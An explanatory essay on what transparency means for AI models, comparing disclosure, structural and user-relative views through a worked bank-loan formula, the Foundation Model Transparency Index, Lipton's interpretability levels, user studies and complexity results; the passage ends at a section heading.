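# Transparency of AI models: what it means, and whether it belongs to the model or to the people who use it

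## What transparency means for an AI model

By the usual definition, an AI model is transparent to the extent that people can see its inputs, weights and algorithm. Transparency was the most common principle in 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, according to a count cited in *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020). But people who call for transparency often mean different things by it, some of which have little to do with weights or algorithms.

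### The parts of a model

A model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. In older programs, a person wrote the rule by hand. In machine learning, which underlies most current AI, a computer works out the rule from examples, called training data, and stores it as numbers, called weights. The model applies these weights to each new set of inputs. "Algorithm" can mean either the procedure that sets the weights during training or the one that applies them afterwards, and writers on transparency do not always make clear which they mean.

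Suppose a bank uses a very small model to decide on loans. It takes three inputs about each applicant: annual income in tens of thousands, the number of missed payments, and years in the current job. The model computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years in job

and approves the loan if the score is 5 or more. The weights are 2, −3 and 1. The algorithm that applies them is to multiply, add, and compare the total with 5. The training data would be the bank's records of past borrowers and whether they repaid. An applicant who earns 30,000, has missed one payment and has spent one year in her job scores 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, so the bank refuses her. With no missed payment she would have scored 7.

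Engineers generally regard a formula of this kind, called a linear model, as easy to interpret because such models "simply weight the elements of the input by a factor" (*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can have billions of weights, and no single weight means anything to a reader. Such a model is usually called a black box. *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, uses the phrase for models too complicated for even expert users to understand fully. A footnote adds a second sense, a proprietary model that its owner keeps from users. The bank's formula would be a black box in the second sense if the bank kept it secret, even though the arithmetic is simple.

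Explainable AI is the field that tries to make models and their outputs understandable. Some of its researchers build models simple enough to follow. Others leave the model as it is and explain its output afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Mihály Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, divides the methods into global and local ones. A global method tries to explain the whole model, for instance by building a simpler model that behaves the same way. A local method explains one output and the outputs for similar inputs. LIME, a well-known local method, fits a linear approximation to the black box's behaviour around a single case. If a black box refused an applicant, LIME could give her something that looks like the bank's formula and roughly holds for people much like her.

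### What there is to see, and who has to see it

Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, give a definition close to the usual one. They define transparency as how accessible a system's "internal mechanics, training, and prediction process are to a user", so a perfectly transparent system shares all its source code and training data. They credit this definition to the Royal Society, but the Society's own wording, in a briefing it has since archived, is much looser. It says that "transparent" implies "some level of accessibility to the data or algorithm", without specifying who gets access or how much is enough. The briefing lists the word alongside "interpretable", "explainable", "justifiable" and "contestable", and the Society acknowledges that people use all these terms inconsistently.

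Under *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, transparency begins with telling people that AI is in use. It "does not in general extend to" source code or proprietary datasets, which may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. A bank could meet this principle without publishing its model's weights if it told applicants that a model scores them, described the main factors in plain words, and gave them what they need to challenge a refusal. A bank that posted its full formula on a public page for engineers would do well on the usual definition of transparency, but it would fail the OECD's if it never told applicants that a model was involved.

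*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a paper by security researchers at ETH Zurich, defines transparency very differently from the OECD. It counts a language model as fully transparent when its developer publishes the weights, all or most of the training data, and the pipeline, meaning the code and documentation for everything from filtering the data to running the finished model. This definition does not depend on whether any user can follow what the weights do. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is fully transparent in this sense. Meta publishes only the weights of Llama 4, and OpenAI publishes none of the three for GPT-5, which customers use through an interface.

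*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) lists seven different definitions of transparency from several areas of research and policy. Researchers who study reproducibility want "important information to reproduce a system's performance", those who study fairness want disclosure "regarding representation and treatment", and those who study interpretability want an "explanation that aids understanding of system functionality". Six of the seven definitions centre on some form of disclosure, and four of those six also require that the people concerned can understand what they receive. Mei and colleagues conclude that the word "transparency" has too many meanings to express a policy aim or a technical claim by itself.

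*Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) calls a model transparent when its decision-making processes "can be observed and understood by users". The added condition matters because users can easily observe a process without understanding it. Héder points out that anyone with access to a machine-learning model can examine every detail of it, and argues that people still call it a black box because they don't understand it. For readers who are comfortable with arithmetic, seeing the bank's formula is nearly enough to understand it. But a user who downloads a language model's freely available weights can inspect all of them and still understand almost nothing about how the model works.

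Recent work has widened the term further. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. They start by defining transparency broadly, as how far the design, development and deployment of AI systems are "visible and understandable to stakeholders". The 13 "transparency features" that respondents rated included training data information and independent audits, but also source citations, privacy policies and ways to seek recourse. The three groups largely agreed on what they wanted from transparency, mainly accuracy and privacy. But people who want the same things from transparency can still disagree on whether, for example, a list of citations makes a model transparent.

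### Interpretability and explainability

Much of the confusion about transparency comes from two related terms, interpretability and explainability. Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a model works. Explainability is how well someone can explain a system's outputs to a given audience, often using a separate method. *Transparent AI* (2025) associates interpretability with the question "How does the model function internally?" and explainability with "Why did the model make a particular decision?" The bank's formula answers the first question. The bank could answer the second without revealing the formula, by writing to tell the applicant that her missed payment took three points off her score and that she fell one point short.

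Many authors distinguish interpretability from explainability in roughly this way. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes interpretability as an inherent quality of the model and explainability as an active process, often post hoc, that produces reasons people can understand. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of medical systems, draws the same contrast between a passive property and an active one, and reserves "transparency" for clarity about a model's structure, data and assumptions.

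*AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) uses the terms in nearly the opposite way from *Tracing the Data Trail*. Its "explainability" broadly matches what the computer scientist Zachary Lipton called interpretability in his influential 2018 taxonomy, and its "interpretability" refers mainly to post-hoc explanations. The chapter also takes its definition of explainability from a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim, but according to a footnote added after publication, they were defining interpretability.

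Writers also disagree about how transparency relates to interpretability and explainability. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) treats both as components of transparency but sets them a different audience. A transparent system must be understandable to people "without technical background", while an interpretable or explainable one need only be understandable to experts in the relevant domain. A loan model that every loan officer could follow might then be interpretable but not transparent. Rozario and Čevora separate the terms more sharply, holding that a model need not be entirely transparent to be interpretable. In *Contextual Trust* (2023), transparency is the degree to which people can understand an opaque system through explanations, so a good post-hoc explanation would make a black box more transparent even if its owner had released nothing. Winfield and colleagues (2021), in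 *IEEE P7001*, found no single definition of transparency in the literature.

Readers learn very little from the statement "this model is transparent" unless the speaker also says what is visible and to whom.

### The opposite meaning in computing

In parts of computer science, "transparency" means nearly the opposite. Turilli and Floridi (2009) note that computer scientists are more likely to use the word for "a condition of information invisibility", in which the user does not notice a process. For example, a programmer may call file storage transparent because a person can save a file without knowing which part of the disk it goes to.

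Both meanings come from glass, which lets people see what is behind it and so goes unnoticed itself. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) distinguishes seeing into a technology from seeing through it, using two terms from Andrada and colleagues. A system has "reflective transparency" when people can inspect and oversee it, and "transparency in use" when they stop noticing it and focus on the task. If the bank's app returned a decision in one second, with no sign that a model was involved, it would have plenty of transparency in use but would break the OECD's first requirement. Debates about AI models are almost always about reflective transparency.

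Larsson and Heintz trace the word "transparency" to a common habit of speaking about knowing as seeing, in which clarity and light stand for knowledge and a black box stands for ignorance. This habit makes it easy to assume that a person who has been shown something now knows it.

### One formula, three readers

Let the bank publish its formula, then, and let three people read it.

A statistician can quickly understand the whole model. She can compute the score of any applicant, real or imaginary. She can also see that one missed payment cancels out 15,000 of annual income, or three years in a job, and that this is the same for everybody because the formula only adds and subtracts. She cannot tell from the formula whether the weights are any good. For that she would need the records of past borrowers, which would show whether a missed payment predicts trouble that strongly.

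The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and what she could do about it. If she can read formulas, and the bank also shows her the values it entered for her, she can work out that she was one point short and that another year in her job or 5,000 more in income would have been enough. She can also spot errors, such as a payment recorded as missed that she made on time. If she can't read formulas, she would learn more from a single sentence about the missed payment than from the formula.

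An auditor checking the bank's formula for unfair treatment can see that sex and ethnicity are not among the inputs. But years in a job tend to be lower for young people and for parents who recently returned to work, and the formula does not show how many of them the bank turns away. To find out, the auditor needs the applicants' records and some assurance that the bank actually uses the formula it published.

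Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, found the same division of interests when they assessed an AI recruitment tool for a municipality. A rejected candidate wants to know why they were rejected, a recruiter how the tool produced its scores, and an auditor whether all candidates get equal treatment. They conclude that transparency is not simply a property of a system. A defender of the usual definition could reply that the bank's formula was equally visible to all three readers, and that the difference was in the readers.

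### Four views and three questions

These definitions reflect four views of what transparency is. The first is that transparency is disclosure, so a model is transparent to the extent that its maker has released information about it, whether or not anyone understands that information. The second is that transparency is a feature of the model's structure, regardless of who is looking. A sum of three terms has this feature, and a network with billions of weights lacks it. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* follows this approach when it adopts Lipton's three levels of transparency. The third is that transparency is a relation between a system and a particular person, just as a text can be legible to one reader and not to another. The fourth is that transparency is what users perceive in a system. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*,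 a study from October 2026, takes this view and sets aside the system's technical properties.

The views disagree on three questions. The first is whether a model becomes more transparent when someone learns to understand it. If the bank leaves its formula alone and someone teaches the applicant to read it, the model becomes more transparent, at least to her, on the relational view, but not on the disclosure or structural views. The second is whether users' reports settle how transparent a model is. Only the perception view says they do, since applicants who tick a box to say that they find the model transparent may still be unable to predict its decisions. The third is whether anyone can quantify transparency if it depends on the audience, as engineers do when they write standards with separate requirements for users, bystanders and experts.

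## The view that transparency is disclosure

On the disclosure view, the bank makes its loan model transparent just by posting the formula on a public page, where anyone can confirm that it is there. Whether readers understand the formula is a separate matter, and people already have other words for that, such as "interpretability".

### Why disclosure is easy to check

Rozario and Čevora, of the consultancy Arca Blanca, defend this use of the word by comparing transparency with interpretability and explainability. A system's interpretability depends on how well its users understand the principles behind it. Rozario and Čevora feel that they understand the principles of neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, but they don't expect most users to. Whether an explanation is good enough also depends on the listener, since "quantum physics", they write, explains a famous physics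 experiment well enough for one of them but not for the other. Practitioners also have no agreed way to measure how good an explanation is. The two conclude that only transparency is "objectively measurable" and therefore suitable for evaluating a system. An evaluator can check whether the source code and training data are available.

Rozario and Čevora also have a practical worry about relying on explanations. Developers who apply several explanation methods to the same model often get conflicting answers about which inputs mattered most, and even about whether an input raised or lowered the output. They cite research in which most developers settled such conflicts arbitrarily, for example by going with their favourite method. A developer with a biased model could pick whichever method failed to reveal the bias. It is harder to hide the bias this way once the model is public, because outsiders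 can choose their own methods.

Rozario and Čevora make a good argument for measuring disclosure, but a weaker one for the claim that transparency is disclosure. They define transparency as access before they argue that people can measure it, so someone who thinks transparency requires understanding could accept every step and reply that they have measured something else. Their argument does give auditors and lawmakers a reason to prefer the disclosure sense, since both need a standard that two inspectors would apply the same way.

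### What disclosure does for people who cannot read it

Most people cannot read source code, but Rozario and Čevora argue that publishing it can still help them, and they compare AI to medicine. Patients take drugs whose chemistry they could not follow, and many approved drugs work in ways nobody understands. Patients trust these drugs because researchers tested them in stages and documented the results. Rozario and Čevora want trust in AI systems to rest on the same kind of evidence, and they value transparency because it lets people other than the makers do the testing.

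For instance, a consumer group could hire a statistician to check the bank's published weights against its records. If she found the penalty for a missed payment too harsh, the group could challenge the bank, and applicants who have never seen the formula would benefit.

The comparison with drugs supports some disclosures better than others. Researchers can run a trial without knowing how a drug works, as long as they can get the drug. Outsiders can likewise test a language model through an ordinary customer account, without its code or weights. But to tell whether the model saw the test questions during training, they need the training data, or at least an honest account of it. If the model did see the questions, a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

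### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to score disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third and latest edition, published in December 2025.

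The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, with no partial credit. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its architecture, its capabilities and risks, and how the company released it. The remaining 36 cover what happens afterwards: who uses the model, what the company forbids, and how it handles incidents.

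The indicator on capabilities shows how scoring works. In the first two editions, scorers gave the point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues decided that such descriptions could be too broad to be useful, as when a company says its language model is capable of "text generation". To earn the point in 2025, a company had to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. Seven of the 13 companies did so.

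The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own practices, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two scorers then independently marked each company on each indicator, giving 1,300 pairs of marks. The scorers agreed on 89.4% of the pairs and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies could then contest their marks or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

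These figures help test the claim that disclosure can be measured objectively. Two scorers who each passed 40% of the items at random would agree about 52% of the time, so 89.4% is good agreement. But the scorers still disagreed on about 11 items per company, and Anthropic (46) and OpenAI (35) are 11 points apart. Anyone can see whether a company has published its weights, but scorers have to judge whether its account of how it processes data is detailed enough. Companies can also earn some points without giving the fact in question. For example, a developer that trained its model on rented computers and doesn't know how much energy they used passes by saying so and naming the supplier that does know.

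The average score in 2025 was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, followed by the smaller companies Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed especially little about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average and eight of the 13 earned none.

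The results pose a problem for the argument from independent testing. Twelve companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its test material overlapped with its training data. Companies currently withhold much of what would make disclosure valuable to people who can't read the disclosures themselves.

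The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but that drop overstates how much disclosure declined. Only nine indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team made the rest by modifying, splitting or merging older ones. Four companies were also new to the index, including the two that came last, according to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Still, some of the decline is real. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, and a few withheld facts they had given before. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Wan and colleagues expect the 2026 edition to show more disclosure about training data, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of it.

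### Openness grades and other scorecards

Other schemes grade released models on how open they are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) grades 16 notable open releases using "yes", "partial" and "no". None of the 16 comes with the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Openness grades cover what other people can download and reuse, whereas many of the index's indicators cover the company, including its organisation chart, its largest government contracts and its protection for whistleblowers.

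Wan and colleagues distinguish "transparency", which they define as public access to information, from "openness", which they define as public access to at least the weights. The five companies with open flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, finished in the bottom half. Writer came second without releasing its weights.

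A company's rank also depends heavily on which disclosures the scorers look for. OpenAI came seventh of 13 in the index and Meta ninth, only four points behind. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores nine companies on what they disclose after release, when they may change a model that people already use. OpenAI came first with 23 points and Meta last with 8. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, grades the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act, with a maximum score of 42. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Meta's Llama 3.2 tied for third with 31 points. Apertus 70B, which Swiss AI designed with the Act in mind, came first.

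Some of this variation comes from differences in models and publication dates rather than the choice of questions. The index scored Meta on Llama 4, a later model than the one in *MÖVE*, and *Silent Updates* came out eight months after the index. Even so, a company can be unusually open about updates and say almost nothing about its training data, as OpenAI does. Its rank then depends on which topic the scorers give more weight.

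### A model with every weight on view

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a hard case for the disclosure view. Anyone can download all 671 billion of its weights, but reading them at one per second without a break would take more than 21,000 years. The model uses about 37 billion of those weights to produce a single token, which is a word or part of a word. A person who worked through that step at one multiplication per second would need over a thousand years, and would still not know why the model produced that token.

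The release is still valuable. Anyone with enough hardware can run a private copy, test it on unpublished questions, and be certain that DeepSeek hasn't changed it. Researchers can examine its internal workings with specialised tools. None of these uses requires a person to follow the whole computation. Rozario and Čevora accept that humans cannot comprehend so many parameters, which is one reason they prefer tests to explanations.

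How transparent R1 is depends on which disclosures count. It is fairly transparent by the usual definition, because its weights and the procedure for applying them are public, though its training data are not. DeepSeek scored only 32 in the index, because the index gives one point for publishing all 671 billion weights, the same as for publishing an organisation chart. DeepSeek earned points for disclosing the hardware it used and how long training took, but none for anything about how people use the model or how the company monitors it after release.

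That scoring is hard to justify without considering readers. The weights contain far more information than any statement about hardware. Giving each one point makes sense if the score is meant to reflect how many questions a reader can get answered, because a person can take in a sentence about hardware but not the weights. A defender of the disclosure view could avoid appealing to readers by counting whatever the maker releases, in any form. But then a company that published only its weights would be more transparent than one that kept them private and answered 72 questions out of 100, and few people who call for transparency would accept that.

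### Seeing without knowing

The most influential critique of the disclosure view, *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018), predates current chatbots. It sets out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Its central complaint is that people treat seeing a system as equivalent to knowing how it works and being able to govern it. R1 is a very clear example of this problem.

Scholars of government drew a similar distinction much earlier. Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow David Heald's contrast between nominal and effective transparency in public bodies. An organisation is nominally transparent if it publishes its documents, but effectively transparent only if outsiders can process and use them. Cynthia Stohl, who studies organisations, would call R1's weights visible but not transparent, because she reserves "transparency" for information that others can engage with.

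Disclosure can also hide information. A company can release so much material that the important part is impossible to find, whether or not it means to. A count of disclosures would reward the company for this. The index is partly protected because its scorers look for specific facts and give no credit for documents that lack them. But a loan applicant, unlike a scorer, isn't paid to search through the documents.

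Ananny and Crawford also object that calls for transparency tend to assume that systems stay the same, although they change. This is a serious problem for models that companies run on their own computers. In the 2025 index, six of the 13 companies had no public protocol for versioning their models, which makes it harder for developers who build on a model to know which version they are using. A downloaded copy of R1 avoids the problem, but many people use open models through a hosting company. *Silent Updates* examined seven such hosts and found that the main gaps in their disclosure concerned changes to the original model and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). A user of a hosted model may therefore inspect the published weights and still not know exactly what is running.

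Ananny and Crawford also object that knowledge does not necessarily bring power. An applicant may learn from the formula that the bank penalizes missed payments heavily, but the bank can keep doing so. They would rather hold the whole system accountable, including the people and institutions around a model, than focus on looking inside the model.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that they never promised understanding, and that nobody can understand or test what a company keeps secret. This seems a good answer to the complaint that seeing is not knowing. Most people can't follow 671 billion numbers, but a few hundred researchers can learn something from them and tell everyone else, so it would be unreasonable to call disclosure a failure.

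But the reply is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't say what companies must disclose. To tell the applicant why it refused her, the bank has to disclose one sentence about her missed payment, not the model's weights. More disclosure also doesn't always improve understanding. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing a model's weights could hinder users. If disclosure is valuable because it leads to understanding, someone has to decide which disclosures do that, and for whom.

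### Who the indicators are for

People who design a scorecard decide whom the information should serve when they write the indicators. Wan and colleagues tightened theirs so that companies would earn points only for useful information, and usefulness depends on the reader. They hope to help policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors. One indicator in the earlier editions made part of the disclosure score depend on whether laypeople could understand a company's account of its model's risks.

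Giving every indicator one point doesn't avoid the problem. The 2025 edition has 12 indicators on how companies acquire training data and one on whether they release the weights. That balance suits a lawyer who suspects that a company trained its model on her client's books, but a security researcher who wants to study the model directly would probably reverse it. Wan and colleagues found a similar division by type of customer. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest, perhaps because business customers take on a model's risks and can use information about its data, while consumers have less use for it.

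The index omits a large part of the transparency that ordinary users want. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, end-users rated citations and sources as significantly more important than builders and policymakers did. The largest gap between what end-users wanted and what they thought was available was in signals of how confident a system is in its answer. None of the index's 100 indicators covers either feature. Only 29% of end-users knew of or had used system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's testing and risks, compared with 73% of builders. Only 28% of end-users agreed that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders.

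These answers record what people noticed, but a system card is public whether or not anyone has heard of it. A defender of the disclosure view can therefore accept all of Smith and colleagues' findings and say that they concern publicity and education. The defender can also accept that the choice of indicators reflects an audience. ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard on AI transparency, goes further and relates items of information to the people who need them. Once the indicators are chosen, most of the marking doesn't depend on who will read the results. For example, IBM disclosed what its model cost to build, and Google did not. A company's total score, however, also depends on which questions someone thought worth asking.

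## The view that transparency is a feature of the model's structure

On the structural view, a model is transparent if its structure is simple enough for a person to follow, whether or not its developer discloses it. The bank's formula is a sum of three terms, so it would be transparent even if the bank kept it locked in a safe. R1 would remain opaque even if DeepSeek published every document it has about the model, because nobody can follow its 671 billion weights.

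### Models that are transparent by construction

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a well-known practical case that people who make high-stakes decisions should use a model they can follow in the first place. Publishing a model helps if it is a black box only because it is proprietary, but not if it is, in her words, "too complicated for any human to comprehend".

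Her argument is based on the fact that an explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model. Suppose the bank replaced its formula with a large neural network and gave applicants a simple formula that agrees with the network for 95% of them. An applicant in the other 5% would receive reasons for a decision the bank never made. This cannot happen with the original formula, because the model is also the explanation.

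FICO, the company behind widely used American credit scores, has cited interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum like the bank's into a probability. A company that chooses a model for this reason needs a notion of transparency that applies before any borrower has seen the model, and the structural view provides one.

### Lipton's three levels

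The usual way to spell out the view comes from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the first version of his 2018 taxonomy. He describes transparency at three levels:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
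- Algorithmic transparency concerns training. People understand the learning algorithm well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will settle on a single solution.

The bank's formula does well at all three. Scoring an applicant takes three multiplications, two additions or subtractions and one comparison. Each weight has a plain meaning, such as three points off for a missed payment. And if the bank fitted the weights with a standard linear method, a statistician could prove that training leads to one solution.

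Even here, decomposability is less secure than it looks, because the statement "a year in the job is worth one point" is true only when the formula includes the same other two inputs. Lipton points out that the link between vaccination and flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age or a weak immune system. Similarly, if the bank added the applicant's age to its formula, the weight on years in the job might shrink or change sign, because older people tend to have held their jobs for longer.

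Suppose the bank uses a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, that is 20 questions deep. It can have 2^20 endpoints, or just over a million. A loan officer could take one applicant through 20 questions in a few minutes, but nobody could take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two types, one based on the model's size and the other on the work needed for a single output. The tree can still be decomposable if every question is in plain words. Its algorithmic transparency depends on how the bank built it. Most methods pick one question at a time and don't guarantee that the finished tree is the best one, but a few produce trees that are provably minimal. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, includes one of these methods, GOSDT. The paper also limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees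 to keep them simulatable.

R1 fails at the first two levels, and Lipton holds that deep networks in general fail at the third, because nobody can guarantee in advance that their training will work on a new problem. But a patient person with a calculator could work through a neural network with three units in minutes. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that with enough inputs, rules or levels they can be less transparent than a compact neural network. This counts against the common claim that linear models are transparent and neural networks are not. It is still consistent with the structural view, because transparency can belong to particular models instead of families.

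A single model can also be transparent at one level and not at another. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a decision tree that recognises handwritten digits with only three checks per image, each on the brightness of one of its 784 pixels. Anyone can follow the tree, yet its author could not see why the training algorithm had picked those pixels. It was right only half the time, but a tree of the same size that used features people can name, such as the number of corners, did much worse. Lipton similarly observes that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match a neural network, and that a weight explains very little when nobody can interpret its input.

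Later writers have changed the third level. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* both use "algorithmic transparency" for the procedure that leads from input to output, whereas Lipton meant the procedure that sets the weights. R1 is arguably algorithmically transparent in the later sense, since anyone can inspect every step it takes, but not in Lipton's. The 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* also nests the levels, so that any simulatable model has the other two properties. The pixel tree is a counterexample under Lipton's definitions.

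### Counting parts

Lipton's levels only sort models into those that qualify and those that don't. To measure how transparent a model is, researchers need a number, and size is the easiest to get. For a linear model, they usually count the nonzero weights, and the bank's formula has three. A training method called lasso sets many weights to exactly zero, so people often describe its models as more interpretable than ordinary linear models with the same inputs. For a tree, researchers count the nodes (the questions and endpoints) or measure the depth.

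Anyone can repeat these counts without consulting a reader. But they can't be compared across different kinds of model, because 30 weights are not equivalent to 30 nodes. Different counts can also give conflicting results for the same tree. The tree with a million endpoints is large by that count but small by the number of questions needed for each prediction, which is 20.

It is also unclear which measure of size matters to people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested size directly by comparing two-input models with eight-input models. Isaac Lage and colleagues ran six studies, with 900 participants in total, on decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. More complex sets slowed people down but had no significant effect on their accuracy. In separate work, Lage's group used people's performance to choose between models, and the chosen models were small by different measures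 on different datasets.

### Counting operations

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure that works for any type of model. The measure counts the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a particular input, as a stand-in for the work a person would have to do.

Their example is a decision tree with two inputs, a and b. When a is −80 and b is 200, the path through the tree is five questions long and takes 17 operations. When a is −64 and b is 115, the path is ten questions long and takes 32. Each question takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended and choosing a branch. The questions therefore account for 15 operations in the first case and 30 in the second. The other two operations in each total are one more look-up and one more check, presumably at the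 endpoint. So the same tree gets different scores for different cases. For the bank this is quite a natural result, since a decision would be easier to explain to some applicants than to others.

Slack and colleagues tested whether the count predicts what people can do. They recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education, and showed each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. Participants worked out each model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then had to give the answer for a slightly changed input without redoing the calculation on the page. The data were synthetic, with two, three or five inputs, so knowledge of a subject could not help. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried.

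| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get half of the single questions right. On the changed input, participants did not do significantly better than that with neural networks. On the original input, their accuracy did not differ significantly between neural networks and logistic regression. Participants took noticeably longer to work through neural networks than the other two models, in some cases more than 30 minutes. They answered questions about the changed input much faster for all three models.

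The study ranks the models as most engineers would expect, but it gives weaker support to the operation count. Participants took longer on every task as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues saw no clear trend in accuracy for the other two models. Because every neural network needed more operations than any logistic regression, they also could not separate the effect of the count from the effect of the model type. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but they never saw a tree or a regression with that many.

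Some of the gap between trees and logistic regression could also come from the layout. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets with blanks to fill in, including a final step that the instructions suggested typing into a search engine. A better worksheet might raise people's scores without changing the model's structure.

### How hard it is to compute an explanation

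In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) try to compare the interpretability of different types of model without human participants. They call one type less interpretable than another if certain questions about its decisions are harder for a computer to answer.

Their models take yes-or-no inputs, so suppose the bank shortens its form to three questions. Does the applicant earn over 30,000? Has she missed a payment? Has she been in her job for more than two years? A yes is worth 2, −3 and 1 points in that order, and the bank approves anyone with at least 2 points. An applicant with a good income, a missed payment and a new job scores 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, and the bank refuses her. Barceló and colleagues study three queries about a case like hers:

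- Minimum change: what is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to reverse the decision? Here it is one. Without the missed payment she would have 2 points.
- Minimum sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of her answers that settles the decision, whatever the others are? The missed payment is enough alone, because the best total anyone can reach with one is 0.
- Counting completions: if some answers are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? Among the four possible applicants with a good income, the bank approves two.

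Anybody can check all eight combinations of answers to three yes-or-no questions. With 100 questions there are more than 10^30 combinations, too many for even a computer to check one by one. A query is in polynomial time if some method can answer it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. If it is NP-complete, it is as hard as thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found such a method. The class #P contains the counting versions of those problems. Σ₂ᵖ contains NP, and most researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than the NP-complete ones.

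Barceló and colleagues apply the queries to three types of model. Free binary decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that their branches may rejoin. No path in them tests the same feature twice. Perceptrons compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as the bank does. Multilayer perceptrons are standard neural networks.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
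| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Multilayer networks rank worst, or tied for worst, on every query. Whether decision diagrams or perceptrons rank higher depends on the query. Sufficient reasons are easy to find for a perceptron because each input adds or removes a fixed number of points, whatever the other inputs are. A computer can rank the applicant's answers by how much they contributed to the decision and take them in order until they settle the outcome. In a tree, the importance of an answer depends on which other questions lie on the path, so there is no single ranking, and the query is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees.

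Counting is easiest for the diagrams. A computer can start at the endpoints and work upwards, combining the counts from the two branches at each question. For a perceptron, it has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, which is like counting the ways to pack a bag without going over a weight limit. That is hard in general, but a computer can approximate the answer quickly, and can also find it exactly when the weights are small whole numbers like the bank's. For multilayer networks, exact counting is hard even with small whole-number weights, and under standard assumptions there is no quick way to approximate the answer either.

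#### The assumptions behind the table

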